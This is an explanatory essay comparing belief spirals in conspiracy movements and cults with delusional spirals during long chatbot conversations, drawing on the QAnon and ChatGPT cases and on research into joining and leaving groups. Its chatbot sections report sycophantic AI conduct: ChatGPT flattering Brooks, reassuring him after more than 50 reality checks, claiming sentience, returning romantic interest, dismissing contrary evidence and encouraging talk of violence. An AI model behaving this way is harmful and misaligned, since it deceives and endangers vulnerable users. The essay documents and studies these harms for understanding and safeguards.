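# Belief spirals in groups and with AI chatbots, and what research on leaving groups suggests for safeguards

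## Two cases and the terms needed to compare them

In a belief spiral, a person's false belief and the responses it receives strengthen each other. Those responses can come from other people, as in a conspiracy movement (a loose, often online community whose members believe that a hidden group controls events) or a high-control group, which many people would call a cult. Since 2025, journalists and psychiatrists have described a newer route, in which people reach false and damaging beliefs through long private conversations with an AI chatbot such as ChatGPT. Researchers have spent decades studying how people leave groups but have barely begun to study how they leave chatbot spirals. How similar are the two routes, and does knowing how people leave one help with the other?

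### Jitarth Jadeja and QAnon

Jitarth Jadeja, from Sydney, Australia, began following QAnon in December 2017. Its followers believe that Donald Trump is fighting a cabal of child-abusing politicians and celebrities, and that an anonymous government insider, "Q", leaks news of the fight in cryptic posts. Jadeja told CNN in October 2020 that Trump's election had so surprised him that he gave up on mainstream news. He turned to Infowars, the outlet of the conspiracy theorist Alex Jones, where he heard of Q. He had spent 15 years trying to finish a degree, had pulled away from friends and was, he thinks, deeply depressed. Soon he was reading Q's posts and other believers' interpretations for hours a day, and his father was one of the few people he could discuss them with. He wrote in a Reddit post, which appears in Boing Boing's *A rare interview with a recovering QAnoner* (2020), that Q gave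 him purpose, meaning and, "perhaps saddest of all", joy.

Q's predictions kept failing, but one proof still convinced Jadeja. A follower had asked Q to get Trump to say "tip top", and months later Trump did. In June 2019 Jadeja looked into it and found a YouTube compilation of Trump using the phrase on other occasions. He felt "shattered". He said in a Washington Post interview, reprinted by the Press Herald, that he would probably have killed himself if he hadn't had a loving family. He expected ridicule when he confessed on a Reddit forum devoted to debunking Q, but more than a hundred people answered, nearly all of them kindly. He told CNN that "these guys put me back together again."

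### Allan Brooks and ChatGPT

On 6 May 2025 Allan Brooks, a 47-year-old recruiter living outside Toronto, watched a video about pi with his eight-year-old son, then asked ChatGPT about it. He said that mathematics looked like a two-dimensional approach to a four-dimensional world, and ChatGPT called this "incredibly insightful". *Man vs. Machine* (Milton, 2026) follows the next weeks almost day by day. Within 48 hours Brooks was obsessed with "chronoarithmics", a theory in which numbers change over time. By 15 May he was warning the US National Security Agency and the Canadian police that the theory could break modern encryption. He ate little, slept badly and scanned the school drop-off line for agents. His older brother told him to snap out of it, so Brooks played the matter down around him and carried on.

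The New York Times analysed the transcript for an article that also ran in DT Next as *Chatbots can go into a delusional spiral. Here’s how it happens*. The transcript covered 300 hours of conversation, with 90,000 words from Brooks and more than a million from ChatGPT. Brooks had asked for a reality check more than 50 times, and each time the reply reassured him. He was unsettled that almost none of the experts he wrote to answered. On 24 May he put the theory to Google's Gemini as a neutral hypothetical. Gemini's reply rated the chance that it was true as "extremely low (approaching 0%)". For half an hour he pasted each chatbot's answers into the other, until he could no longer deny that the discovery was false.

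Brooks told NPR that he felt shame and had suicidal thoughts afterward (*AI chatbots upended their lives. Now they're finding support from each other*, 2026). He complained to OpenAI, ChatGPT's maker. *Practical tips for reducing chatbot psychosis* (2025), by the former OpenAI safety researcher Adler, documents that the company's first replies were generic. Brooks then helped build a support group, the Human Line, and sued OpenAI.

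Brooks's account is better documented than Jadeja's because a transcript supports it, while Jadeja's relies on his own memory and his sister's. Reports also differ on how long Jadeja's involvement lasted. The dates he gives imply about eighteen months, while CNN reported two years and the Post two and a half. Both men also got out and chose to talk about it. People who still hold such beliefs rarely give that kind of interview, so neither case can show how often the kind of evidence that changed these two men's minds has no effect.

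### Conspiracy movements, high-control groups and "cults"

A conspiracy belief is a belief that a hidden group is secretly behind events. Jadeja held one as part of the QAnon movement, which CNN called a "virtual cult" and his sister remembered thinking "not unlike a religious cult". The comparison fits his absorption in QAnon but not much of how the movement worked. A high-control group regulates its members' relationships, information and conduct, and makes it hard to leave. Researchers who track disinformation told CNN that QAnon had no leadership and no set doctrine. Jadeja wore out his friends by talking only about QAnon, but nobody forbade him to see them, and no one had the power to hold him when he stopped believing.

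Scholars also disagree about the word "cult". In everyday speech it is an accusation, and people have applied it to small or unfamiliar religions that did their members no special harm. Scholars of religion therefore often prefer "new religious movement", though some former members and clinicians reply that this neutral term leaves out coercion. The two terms also cover different groups. Many new religious movements let people come and go, and a political sect or a sales organisation can control its members closely without being religious. "High-control group" has the advantage of naming the conduct that matters for leaving.

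### Why a shared conspiracy belief is not normally a delusion

In psychiatry, a delusion is narrower than a stubbornly held false belief. The American Psychiatric Association's diagnostic manual, the DSM, describes delusions as "fixed beliefs that are not amenable to change in light of conflicting evidence". *I was trying to save the world*, a study of Western Buddhist meditators, quotes this wording and notes that it could cover many religious beliefs and conspiracy theories that clinicians would not necessarily consider delusional. A further condition excludes most of these. A delusion must also be a belief "not ordinarily accepted by other members of the person's culture or subculture", according to the definition that *Recent Work on the Nature and Development of Delusions* quotes from the manual's fifth edition.

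QAnon had a subculture. CNN counted at least 12.8 million interactions on QAnon-related Facebook pages and groups based outside the United States in the first nine months of 2020.

A belief stops counting as a delusion once enough people hold it, and the reason has to do with how people acquire it. *Conspiracy Beliefs and Monothematic Delusions* cites the philosopher Dominic Murphy, who argues that we think it normal for people to pick up weird beliefs from the culture around them. Most of what anyone knows comes from other people. Someone who takes a strange belief from a community may therefore be learning in the ordinary way from unreliable sources, while someone who arrives at one alone, when everyone nearby disagrees, seems to need another explanation. Conspiracy beliefs fit the first description because they have familiar themes, spread by testimony and bind groups together. Jadeja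 took his from radio guests and from minor online celebrities who "decrypted" Q's posts.

Psychiatrists have terms for beliefs that fall short of delusion. *Extreme Overvalued Beliefs* defines an overvalued idea as a rigid, preoccupying belief that others in the person's subculture share, and that the person amplifies and defends. *Pathological fixation on shared beliefs* describes delusion-like beliefs, which fit the person's background but which a clinician could easily mistake for delusions. The psychiatrist Karl Jaspers saw little to gain from separating these two categories, but he thought it important to distinguish both from delusion because he considered delusion a symptom of disease.

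*Technology-Themed Persecutory and Related Presentations of Delusions in the Digital Age*, a 2026 review, places conspiracy belief and delusion on a continuum instead of drawing a firm boundary between them. Two people can believe the same claim about 5G masts, one with ordinary conviction and the other with delusional intensity. People who scored high on delusion-proneness were also more likely to endorse conspiracy beliefs about the pandemic and slower to revise them. On this view, a clinician should ask how strongly the person holds the belief, how much of their life it fills and what damage it does. This seems a good guide to who needs help. Jadeja could talk about nothing else and says he would have cheered Hillary Clinton's execution, which was no less serious because thousands of others agreed with him.

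Brooks is harder to classify. No subculture shared his belief in chronoarithmics, although some of his friends got swept up in it for a while, so the clause about culture does not cover him. But his belief was hardly fixed, since he doubted it from the first night and dropped it the same day he got a clear answer against it. Two professionals who considered his case disagreed. Nina Vasan, a Stanford psychiatrist who read hundreds of pages of the chat for the New York Times, saw "signs of a manic episode with psychotic features" and thought his cannabis use was significant. Brooks's own therapist did not think he was psychotic or clinically delusional. Neither examined him while he held the belief. Vasan worked from the transcript, and the therapist first met him in July, weeks after the belief had collapsed.

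### Spirals, reality testing and exit

A delusional spiral is a belief spiral that develops in conversation with a chatbot. The term describes a course of events without implying a diagnosis, so it fits Brooks whichever professional was right. Members of the Human Line also speak of "spirals" when the main problem is an unhealthy emotional attachment. *Characterizing the spiral* (Augustin, Pollak and Morrin, 2026) uses a narrower term, AI-associated delusions, for persistent false beliefs that develop through sustained interaction with an AI. It distinguishes these from general emotional harm and from trusting a chatbot too much.

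Sycophancy is a chatbot's tendency to agree with, flatter or elevate the user more than the facts warrant. When Brooks objected early on that he had not finished high school, ChatGPT listed people without formal degrees who had "reshaped everything", including Leonardo da Vinci. Sycophancy comes partly from training, in which developers adjust models to suit the scores that human raters give to sample replies. *Technological folie à deux* (Dohnány, Kurth-Nelson and colleagues, 2026) explains that validation feels good to raters.

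Reality testing means checking a belief against evidence or against people who do not share it. Jadeja did it when he searched for other occasions on which Trump had said "tip top". Brooks's 50-odd requests to ChatGPT hardly count, since he was asking the source of the claim to confirm it. Checking with a second source can also fail. Milton reports that Brooks had tried Gemini with leading prompts about a week before his successful attempt, and it answered that a viable chronoarithmics would make him a modern Einstein. The New York Times attributed the later success to Gemini seeing the whole story at once, with no long conversation behind it. When its reporters gave Gemini and Anthropic's Claude excerpts from the middle of the chat, both systems encouraged the fantasy much as ChatGPT had. That supports the explanation, but the failed first attempt suggests that Brooks needed a neutral question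 as well as a fresh start.

Exit is the process of leaving a group or a spiral, in conduct, in belief or in both. Disengagement means that a person stops taking part, whether or not they change their mind. Facebook banned QAnon pages and groups in October 2020, and a follower who lost a group that week and never looked for another had disengaged, even if he still believed all of QAnon's claims. Jadeja and Brooks stopped believing before they stopped taking part. Hours after he had stopped believing ChatGPT, Brooks was still typing to it, demanding that it report itself to OpenAI. Conduct can also change first. A co-founder of the Human Line who goes by Dex told NPR that the hardest members to accommodate are people who have recently come out of a spiral and still speak of their chatbot with reverence.

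### The dispute over "AI psychosis"

Newspapers usually call cases like Brooks's "AI psychosis". The term is not a diagnosis, and many clinicians who study these cases dislike it, for different reasons.

One objection to the term "psychosis" is that it can include hallucinations and disordered thinking as well as delusions, while the reported cases mostly involve delusions. James MacCabe, a professor of psychosis studies at King's College London, told Wired that "AI delusional disorder" would be a better term. O'Toole (2025) passed his remark on to a linguists' mailing list in *AI psychosis, AI delusional disorder*.

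Karthik Sarma, a psychiatrist at the University of California, San Francisco, objects instead to the label's implication that chatbots cause psychosis. In UCSF Magazine's *Can AI Cause Psychosis?* he proposes "AI-associated psychosis", because heavy chatbot use may be a symptom. One of his patients takes a lot of showers at the onset of mania, and nobody would say the showers cause it. A chatbot might also worsen or hasten an episode that would have happened anyway.

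John Torous, a Harvard psychiatrist who treats psychosis, thinks the label "AI psychosis" groups together things that need separating. In the Harvard Gazette's *What to make of 'AI psychosis'?* (2026), he describes four roles a chatbot can play. As a catalyst, it sets off symptoms in a person with no history of psychosis. As an amplifier, it worsens existing symptoms. As a co-author, it helps build a story that pushes the user towards dangerous acts. Torous's example is the teenager who broke into Windsor Castle in 2021 intending to kill the queen, after a chatbot had endorsed his claim to be an assassin. When the chatbot is the object, the delusion is about the chatbot itself, as when a user believes it has supernatural powers. Most readers take "AI psychosis" to mean only the catalyst role, which Torous believes is very rare. He expected a wave of patients when the news stories began, but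 none came.

The best count so far mostly supports his view. Psychiatric News' *AI Psychosis More Common in Patients in Their First Episode* (2026) summarises a search of records at Vanderbilt University Medical Center, where clinicians had noticed more patients with AI-related delusions. Of 215,712 people who received mental health care there between December 2022 and April 2026, the researchers classed 28 as having psychosis linked to chatbot use. The chatbot was an amplifier in 64% of those cases, the object in 21%, and rarely a catalyst. The search covered one hospital system and used a clinically unvalidated rating scale. The count also includes only patients whose records show psychosis, so it would probably exclude someone like Brooks, who sought a therapist after the belief had gone and whose therapist judged that he was not psychotic.

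*AI psychosis is not a new threat*, a 2025 commentary, argues that AI psychosis is probably not a new diagnostic entity, because people with psychosis have always incorporated the technology of their day into their delusions. The commentary acknowledges one critical difference, which Torous also stresses: unlike a television, a chatbot answers back. Augustin and colleagues suggest that delusions about technology may be giving way to delusions that people build in conversation with it, but they offer this as a working hypothesis and note that no reported case has established that a chatbot caused a delusion.

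They doubt that schizophrenia is the right model for people with no psychiatric history. They propose closer comparisons with susceptibility to conspiracy belief and with ideological capture in groups and cults, where social influence works on a person who hears no dissent. They based this view on a literature review and did not test it by comparing chatbot users with people who had joined a group.

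## How people join conspiracy movements and high-control groups, and why they stay

People often stay in a group for different reasons than they joined. Someone may come for the company and accept the doctrine months later, or come out of curiosity, give up a job and most old friends, and then find it too hard to leave. Much of what researchers know about joining comes from studies of religious groups, and a surprising share comes from studies of one, the Unification Church of the Korean preacher Sun Myung Moon.

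### Who joins

Research reviewed in *Are psychologists aware of group psychological abuse?* (Tinelli, Destratis and colleagues, 2026) does not support the idea that everyone who joins an abusive group had a mental disorder beforehand. It puts more weight on circumstances, such as a period of transition, a personal crisis, conflict at home or a lack of close friends, at the moment when a group offers warmth and a shared mission. Still, a common explanation is that something was already wrong with the person. The 232 Italian psychologists surveyed for the paper mainly described members as vulnerable, suggestible and in need of belonging.

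Eileen Barker, a sociologist at the London School of Economics, reached a similar view of the "Moonies", as the press called Moon's followers. She gave questionnaires to members and to a control group. *Tuna-fishing Messiah* (Sexton, 1984), a review of her book *The Making of a Moonie*, reports that members were no less educated than other people, had no measurably worse mental health, and often came from happy families. Their happiness and confidence had tended to dip at a later age than usual. Barker also asked what people's ideals had been when the church approached them. Members differed most from everyone else in answering that they had wanted "something" but did not know what.

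### Lofland and Stark's seven conditions

Someone who wants "something" could end up in many different groups. In *Becoming a World-Saver*, Lofland and Stark (1965) tried to explain why a few people joined this one. They spent more than a year among its first American followers and identified seven conditions for conversion. They compared the conditions to a funnel because each one reduces the number of people who might still convert.

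1. **Tension.** Converts had long felt an acute gap between the life they had and the one they wanted. Elmer, a factory worker who had twice failed at college, saw himself as a young Edison and was collecting parts for a tiny helicopter to herd cattle.
2. **A religious view of problems.** People who explained the same sort of troubles in psychiatric terms did not convert. One former soldier moved back and forth between the group's headquarters and a psychiatric ward, unable to decide.
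3. **Seeking.** Ordinary churches had disappointed the converts, and they were looking for something better. One man had been going to Religious Science in the morning and a fundamentalist service in the evening.
4. **A turning point.** A move, an illness, a lost job or the end of a course had closed off their old plans. Merwin had just gone bankrupt after the city condemned the house he wanted to let to students.
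5. **A bond with a member.** Converts became attached to someone in the group while they still found its doctrine strange. Bertha, the first to convert, was friends with two other housewives, Minnie Mae and Alice. Merwin was Alice's husband, and Elmer worked with Merwin.
6. **Weak ties outside.** Most converts had nobody close enough to notice what was happening and object. One student did have such a tie. His new wife was ashamed to be at the meetings, and one night he announced in tears that he was finished with the group, although he still thought its message was probably true. He took months to stop believing it.
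7. **Intensive interaction.** The other six conditions were enough for a person to profess belief. To give the group their time, money and labour, converts also needed daily contact with committed members. Miss Lee, the group's missionary, won only verbal agreement from her first five American converts until she moved into Merwin and Alice's house.

Lofland and Stark had full information on 15 of the 21 converts, and all 15 met their conditions. But they had worked out those conditions by studying the same people, so this is weaker support than it sounds. They also admit that many people live with worse tensions and never join anything. Personal ties seem to explain more than tensions do. In their words, "final conversion was coming to accept the opinions of one's friends." They thought the group had no special appeal to these converts beyond being there and able to make its pitch.

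It is unclear how far the model applies to other groups. It was offered in 1965 as a reasonable starting point for studying them. But Breschel reports in the Encyclopedia of Religion and Society that Lofland later said it was never meant for wider use, only as an example of how to build a model for one movement. The model would need changes to cover Jadeja, who was looking for political news when he found Q.

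### Needs, narrative and network

Arie Kruglanski, a psychologist who studies violent extremism, explains it with three elements: a need, a narrative and a network. The need is to matter and to have the respect of people whose opinion counts. Failure, humiliation, the threat of losing one's standing or the chance to become a hero can make it urgent. The narrative is an account of a wrong and who is to blame for it. It offers a way to satisfy the need by presenting the fight against them, in the extremist's case a violent one, as honourable. The network consists of people who already accept the narrative. They make it believable by treating it as obvious, and they give newcomers the respect they lacked. The elements can arrive in a different order, as when someone follows a friend into a network before caring about its cause.

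Jadeja's unfinished degree and the purpose he found in Q fit this model quite well, though his network was thin. But Kruglanski studies violence, which most conspiracy believers never commit, and the model is easy to fit to a life once we know how it turned out. Almost everyone wants to matter, so we can't predict who will join from that need alone. We also have to consider the narrative and the network, which both depend partly on whom a person happens to meet.

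### How people enter conspiracy communities online

In *What Makes People Join Conspiracy Communities?*, Phadke, Samory and Mitra (2020) studied what people did on Reddit before they joined a conspiracy forum. They identified 56 such forums and 30,000 users who would later post or comment in one. They matched these users with 30,000 who never did, but who had joined Reddit at a similar time, had posted about as much and had used similar forums. Direct exchanges with people already active in the conspiracy forums were the most important social precursor of joining. Being pushed to the margins of other communities also mattered. Both predicted joining better than signs of anger, sadness or anxiety in users' writing.

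This agrees with what Lofland and Stark saw, on a far larger scale. However, "joining" here meant posting in a forum, so a sceptic who posted there to argue would count as a recruit. The matching also cannot rule out that some users were talking to conspiracy believers because they were already partly persuaded.

For *Learning from the Ex-Believers* (2023), Kristen Engel, Phadke and Mitra interviewed 15 former believers, whose experiences covered more than 12 conspiracy theories and almost two decades. They report that people often already leaned towards conspiracy theories when they went online, and that recommended content, conversations in online communities and self-reflection prompted by other people then developed this leaning further.

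For *'I think youtube's turning me into a flat earther'*, Matthias, Benn and Harkin (2025) approached nine former members of online conspiracy communities and interviewed the four who agreed. All four had noticed that people tended to find conspiracy videos around the time of an important life event, such as a break-up, a death or the birth of a child. One had lost several relatives and was off work, with a lot of spare time for YouTube. The site kept recommending conspiracy videos, and this interviewee remembers saying the words that became the paper's title. Another found that watching had "almost an addicting quality", because it felt like learning the truth. Two spoke of being lonely or isolated.

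The interviewees blamed YouTube's recommendations for much of this. They may be right, but they were recalling what the site had shown them, and Matthias and colleagues did not have their viewing histories. Interviews with four people who were drawn in also can't show how many others saw the same recommendations at an equally bad time in their lives and watched something else.

### What holds people in

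Once people join, the community starts to give them things they would lose by leaving. One of the four interviewees described the appeal of flat-earth circles as "Now I'm somebody", with a higher standing than all those people with PhDs. Another said that a newcomer who typed one of the community's slogans into a live stream's chat would immediately have "loads of friends".

The same people could quickly turn on a member. Interviewees said that the group shunned anyone who asked the wrong question, and that members had phoned the employers of people who crossed them. Some months after leaving, one interviewee switched on a tablet and found 128 missed calls and abusive messages from the group. QAnon put no such pressure on Jadeja, so conspiracy movements evidently differ in how much control they exert. Some exert almost as much as the high-control groups from which researchers have learned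 most about why people stay.

**Small commitments** make it easy to stay at first. Tinelli and colleagues describe a typical sequence of an introductory meeting, a more intensive seminar, and then a residential stay. Each request is only slightly larger than the one before, so the person keeps going along because refusing seems like more trouble. One woman in Lofland and Stark's study took 11 months of persuasion to give up her own flat and move in with the group. Within two months of moving, she had gone from lukewarm belief to total dedication. People with doubts also tend to leave early, so those who remain hear less and less disagreement.

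**Control of information** can begin before a person joins. Sexton reports that the Unification Church held back important facts from its weekend guests, and that 18% of its American members did not realise whose church it was until after they joined. A group can also teach members how to interpret what outsiders tell them. When a soldier in Lofland and Stark's study wrote to his family about his new faith, his mother replied that he was a fanatic and that she prayed he would see his mistake. He was hurt, then decided he was sharing in the rejection Jesus had suffered. Miss Lee had taught that believers would be tested, so his mother's objection became a reason to carry on.

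**Isolation** grows partly because the more members treat criticism as persecution, the less they have to talk about with the people who criticise. Living together and working long hours for the group remove most of the remaining chances to talk with outsiders, so few groups need to physically confine members.

**Loaded language** is the psychiatrist Robert Jay Lifton's term for stock phrases that settle a question before anyone has thought about it. Lifton studied people whom the Chinese Communist Party had put through "thought reform" around 1950. Moon's early followers called a spell of doubt an "attack of Satan", and a member who thought of it that way would look for help resisting it and be unlikely to ask whether the doubt was justified. Flat-earthers dealt with dissenters in a comparable way, sometimes accusing them of being government agents.

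**Confession** was another of Lifton's themes. A group that expects its members to disclose their faults learns what each of them is ashamed of, and it also makes doubt hard to share. Barker (2011), in *Stepping out of the Ivory Tower*, recalls that Unificationists could hardly discuss certain things with one another, because the listener might feel bound to report doubts and misdemeanours to the leaders. They could not discuss them with outsiders either, because they regarded outsiders as satanic. Some talked to Barker, who lived in their centres for days or weeks at a time and was neither a member nor an outsider of that kind. Members who cannot share their doubts can easily believe that nobody else has any, even when several others do.

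**Sunk costs** are what a person has already given up and cannot get back. Two of the first women to join Miss Lee's group had deserted their husbands and children, and converts handed their wages to a common fund. People who have given up that much cannot admit they were mistaken without also admitting that they gave it up for nothing.

In *Using the Bounded Choice Model as an Analytical Tool*, the sociologist Janja Lalich (2004) tries to explain how these pressures work together by dividing a cult into four parts. Charismatic authority is the emotional bond that makes followers accept what the leader does. The transcendent belief system explains past, present and future, and prescribes exactly how members must change themselves to be saved. Systems of control are the explicit rules. Systems of influence are the pressures of daily life with other members, from whom a newcomer learns how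 to think and behave. When all four support one another, members face no meaningful checks on their beliefs, and the most dedicated eventually shut out contrary evidence on their own.

Lalich calls the result "bounded choice". Members still make decisions and feel free in making them, but they can no longer imagine a life outside the group, so they don't consider leaving. Her main example is Heaven's Gate, where 39 members killed themselves in California in March 1997. The idea explains how people can sincerely choose something they would never have chosen before they joined. It is less useful for predicting who will leave, because the former Heaven's Gate members Lalich interviewed had lived in the same closed system and still managed to imagine leaving it.

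### Do failed predictions strengthen belief?

For almost seventy years, the standard example of how sunk costs affect belief was a small flying-saucer group near Chicago. Its leader, Dorothy Martin, predicted that a flood would devastate North America on 21 December 1954 and that aliens would rescue her followers beforehand. In *When Prophecy Fails* (1956), the psychologists Leon Festinger, Henry Riecken and Stanley Schachter, who had joined the group under false pretences, reported that the failed prediction made believers more committed and that they began seeking recruits, whom they had previously shunned. Festinger explained this with his theory of cognitive dissonance, according to which people feel discomfort when they notice that their beliefs conflict with the facts, and try to reduce it. Winning converts would help because a belief seems more credible when more people hold it.

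In *Debunking "When Prophecy Fails"*, Kelly (2025) examined Festinger's newly unsealed papers and concluded that the original study's central claims were false and that its authors knew it. The group had been recruiting for months before the predicted date. Its members had written to magazines, planned a book and tried hard to persuade visiting teenagers. After the date passed, Martin recanted and the group soon dissolved.

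Riecken had also let the members treat him as a spiritual authority, "Brother Henry". On the night the prophecy failed, he mocked Martin's first attempt to explain the failure and walked out. Charles Laughead, a doctor who had lost his job over the prophecy, followed him outside, and Riecken begged him for help with his own supposed doubts. Laughead answered that he had "cut every bridge" and "can't afford to doubt". Riecken went back in and declared his faith restored, and Martin then wrote the message saying that the group's goodness had prevented the flood. Laughead's words vividly describe sunk costs, but a researcher had deliberately prompted them.

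Studies of other groups have mostly had results similar to Kelly's. He cites work on Pentecostals, a Baha'i sect and Jehovah's Witnesses in which a failed prophecy did not lead to a burst of recruiting and in several cases reduced it. He also argues that scholars have overestimated how often groups survive such failures, because collapsed groups are harder to find and study.

The historian Aaron Gulyas, who is not fully persuaded by Kelly, told The Debrief's *Alarm Bells Went Off* that Kelly focuses too narrowly on recruiting, and that Martin's and the Laugheads' commitment to UFO belief deepened after the prophecy failed. Kelly does not count this, because the failed prophecy did not disprove a general belief in aliens. Both points can be true. Martin's followers gave up a dated prediction, and some kept a more general outlook that no single date could disprove. Q's followers may have found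 it even easier to keep believing, since there was usually another post to interpret after each prediction failed. The Chicago case does not show that evidence against a belief normally makes people hold it more strongly.

### The dispute over brainwashing

In the mid-1970s, anxious parents in Britain and the United States heard that groups like Moon's used techniques that were nearly impossible to resist or reverse. Some paid "deprogrammers" tens of thousands of dollars or pounds to kidnap their adult children and hold them until they gave up the faith. Not all clinicians who treated former members supported deprogramming, but many described deliberate and powerful manipulation. They could point to the weekend workshops, where, according to Sexton's review, guests were never left alone, had no time to reflect and were smothered with bogus affection.

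Barker tested the claim by following more than 1,000 people who had agreed to attend a residential workshop in the London area in 1979. Ninety per cent did not join, and most of those who did had left of their own accord within two years. Sexton, citing Barker's book, reports that 10% joined for more than a week and 4% were still full-time members two years later. An American study of 104 potential recruits had very similar results. Barker concluded that the techniques were neither irresistible nor irreversible, and that joining was considerably closer to rational choice than to brainwashing.

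Defenders of the mind-control view reply that no serious person had claimed mind control worked on everyone. They argue that a drug can be effective without helping every patient, and that it is remarkable for a single weekend to turn 4% of its guests into full-time missionaries. This is a fair point about the percentage, though the guests were not a random sample of the public, since they were already interested enough to give up a weekend. It does not support the claim parents were hearing, that their children could not get out without help.

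The sociologist Stephen Kent has suggested that groups use brainwashing to keep members, not to recruit them, which would reconcile much of the evidence. Barker's figures show that most people can resist a recruitment workshop and that most recruits leave early, when they have given up little and still have friends outside the group. They are much weaker evidence about someone who has spent fifteen years inside, married another member and handed over a career's earnings, which is the kind of person Lalich's theory is about. The word "brainwashing" is used for both situations, which is a good reason to avoid it.

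The two sides had also been studying different people. Clinicians mostly see former members who are distressed enough to ask for help. People who drifted away after a few months and felt fine rarely go to a clinic or answer a researcher's advertisement, and samples of former members exclude everyone who never left. These samples can show what involvement was like and suggest how it worked, but not how many recruits stay or how many are harmed. Without a comparison group, they also cannot show that loneliness or bereavement led people to join, since many lonely and bereaved people don't join.

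Hindsight also alters the accounts. All four of Matthias and colleagues' interviewees said they had never completely believed. That may be true, or it may be more comfortable to remember it that way. Listeners can also have expectations about what former members will say. Barker watched four former members of new religions speak to an audience of mostly converts' relatives, who pressed them to say how they had been brainwashed. When they answered that they had liked the ideas and the enthusiasm, and had later become disillusioned or wanted to move on, a woman stood up and shouted, "We don't want to hear this."

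Current members have the opposite bias and tend not to mention the group's problems. To avoid both problems, Barker insisted on a complete list of the church's British members, chose her interviewees from it at random, and compared their questionnaires with those of non-members. She needed about two years to get access on those terms. Nobody has a comparable list for QAnon or for flat-earthers on YouTube.

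## How people enter delusional spirals with chatbots

Nobody has a complete list of people who have been through a delusional spiral. Researchers have found many of them through the Human Line, a support group that Allan Brooks helped to build. The group had documented almost 300 cases by early 2026, according to *Sycophantic Chatbots Cause Delusional Spiraling, Even in Ideal Bayesians* (Chandra, Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues, 2026). Chatbots usually save conversations, so researchers can read how the belief grew in some of these cases. When they study former members of groups, they mostly have to rely on what the members remember.

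### From practical questions to a mission

Spirals often start with ordinary use. In *AI-Induced Delusional Spirals*, Yang, Schoenwald and colleagues (2026) interviewed nine people who said they had been through one. Many had begun with practical or creative work, then moved on to emotional support, role-play or intense collaboration. One had used the chatbot as a resource tool, but said that "eventually that turned into some emotional venting."

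*Characterizing Delusional Spirals through Human-LLM Chat Logs* (Moore, Anthis and colleagues, 2026) found the same drift in the chat logs of 19 users. One user asked for career advice, moved on to spiritual life and romance, and was soon planning a wedding with a character the chatbot was playing. Another, who was writing a screenplay, had the chatbot play a recurring character and fell in love after it wrote love letters. The two studies share many participants, so they confirm each other less strongly than studies with separate samples would.

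Danish psychiatrists have described a student in his twenties whose case began similarly. He had used ChatGPT for everyday tasks until he uploaded about 200 pages of his diary and asked for a psychological assessment. The answer made him feel that ChatGPT knew him. Over the next four weeks, he came to believe that he belonged to a secret resistance movement and could protect Europe from American tariffs by predicting the stock market.

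Moore and colleagues noticed that conversations commonly took two directions after turning personal or philosophical. Some users treated the chatbot as a partner in discovery and worked out fantastical technologies. Others had a romance with it. Users in both groups tended to believe the chatbot was conscious, and some devised rituals and coded messages to check that it was still "their" chatbot in a new conversation. In Stanford University's *When AI relationships trigger ‘delusional spirals’* (2026), Moore says some users think they have found a "uniquely conscious chatbot".

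For people working on a theory, part of the reward was recognition. In Yang and colleagues' conference poster, *Understanding Lived Experiences During Maladaptive Human-Chatbot Interactions*, one interviewee called the work a "shortcut to being remembered, and to be seen, and to be discovered". This closely resembles the need to matter that Kruglanski describes in people who join extremist movements.

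By this stage, other people's doubts often had little effect. Yang and colleagues' interviewees recalled rejecting concerns from relatives and others around them. One of Moore and colleagues' users took doubts seriously enough to present the chatbot with articles and personal contacts' accounts that contradicted it. The chatbot's replies dismissed this evidence and persuaded the user that discovering "something they have worked very hard to suppress" had put the user in danger. ChatGPT's replies to the Danish student urged him to keep his thoughts from people who did not understand him.

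Many then acted on their beliefs. Yang and colleagues' interviewees publicised their work, contacted outsiders or tried to get patents, while losing sleep and money and straining their relationships. One user in the chat logs, who believed they could see into the future, decided to notify space agencies, and another tried to found a church. The Danish student spent two days roaming the grounds of the national parliament. One of Moore and colleagues' users came to believe that OpenAI was committing genocide against conscious AIs and that its employees had to die. This user died by suicide while messaging the chatbot.

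This sequence is a composite, and no study has counted how many people went through every stage. The progression can also be fast. Brooks went from a question about pi to an obsession within 48 hours. The sequence describes only people who came to harm. A great many others must have moved from work questions to personal ones without entering a spiral, so the early stages are poor warning signs.

### What the chat logs contain

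The 19 logs contained 391,562 messages in 4,761 conversations, and one user accounted for 121,415 of them. Moore and colleagues read samples from every log and drew up 28 codes, each for one kind of message, such as a chatbot claiming to have feelings. They used one of Google's Gemini models to apply the codes to every message and checked 560 of its decisions by hand.

| Kind of message | Average rate across the 19 users | Test messages Gemini flagged that most human raters confirmed |
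|---|---|---|
| Chatbot gives the user or their ideas grand significance | 37.5% of chatbot messages | 4 of 13 |
| Chatbot claims or implies that it is sentient | 21.2% of chatbot messages | 13 of 14 |
| User expresses a delusional belief | 15.5% of user messages | 8 of 12 |

The figure for sentience looks solid, but the one for grand significance does not, because human raters rejected most of the examples that Gemini had flagged. The three raters also disagreed with one another and did not unanimously find grand significance in any of the 20 test messages for this code. Moore and colleagues think the human majority was wrong in at least one of these cases, but the true rate could still be far below 37.5%.

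The preprint also gives conflicting figures for some results. It reports sycophancy in more than 80% of chatbot messages in one place and more than 70% in another. It reports that all 19 users expressed romantic interest in the chatbot, and later that 15 did. Moore and colleagues use 70% and 15 in their summary of the version published at FAccT, a computer science conference on fairness and accountability.

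Even 70% is hard to interpret without a comparison group, because the codes for sycophancy include encouraging the user and summarising what the user just said, which chatbots also do in harmless conversations. Moore and colleagues warn that their codes describe what happened to these users and cannot be used to distinguish delusional conversations from others. The study covered users who had reported harm, and the researchers left out logs with no sign of delusion. About four-fifths of the messages whose model they could identify involved GPT-4o, which OpenAI has since replaced as ChatGPT's default.

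Moore and colleagues used the logs to find which messages tended to come before long conversations. They compared messages at the same relative point in a conversation and measured how much of it was still to come. After either side expressed romantic interest, the conversation went on for more than twice as long as after other messages. After the chatbot claimed to be sentient, it went on for more than 50% longer. Such messages may keep people talking, or people who are already absorbed may both talk for longer and bring up love and consciousness more often. Moore and colleagues allow for both explanations in their abstract, but write in their conclusion that these themes "promoted" very long conversations, which goes beyond their evidence.

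In the three messages after a user expressed romantic interest, the chatbot was 7.4 times more likely than usual to express it in return and 3.9 times more likely to claim or imply sentience. This is better evidence that the chatbot was reinforcing the attachment, because the user's message came first.

The chatbot responded worse to talk of violence. Users expressed a wish to harm others in 82 messages, and the chatbot encouraged them in a third of cases and discouraged them in a sixth. But only two of the 19 users sent five or more such messages, so these proportions mostly describe how the chatbot responded to a couple of very disturbed people.

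### The Human Line's 185 reports

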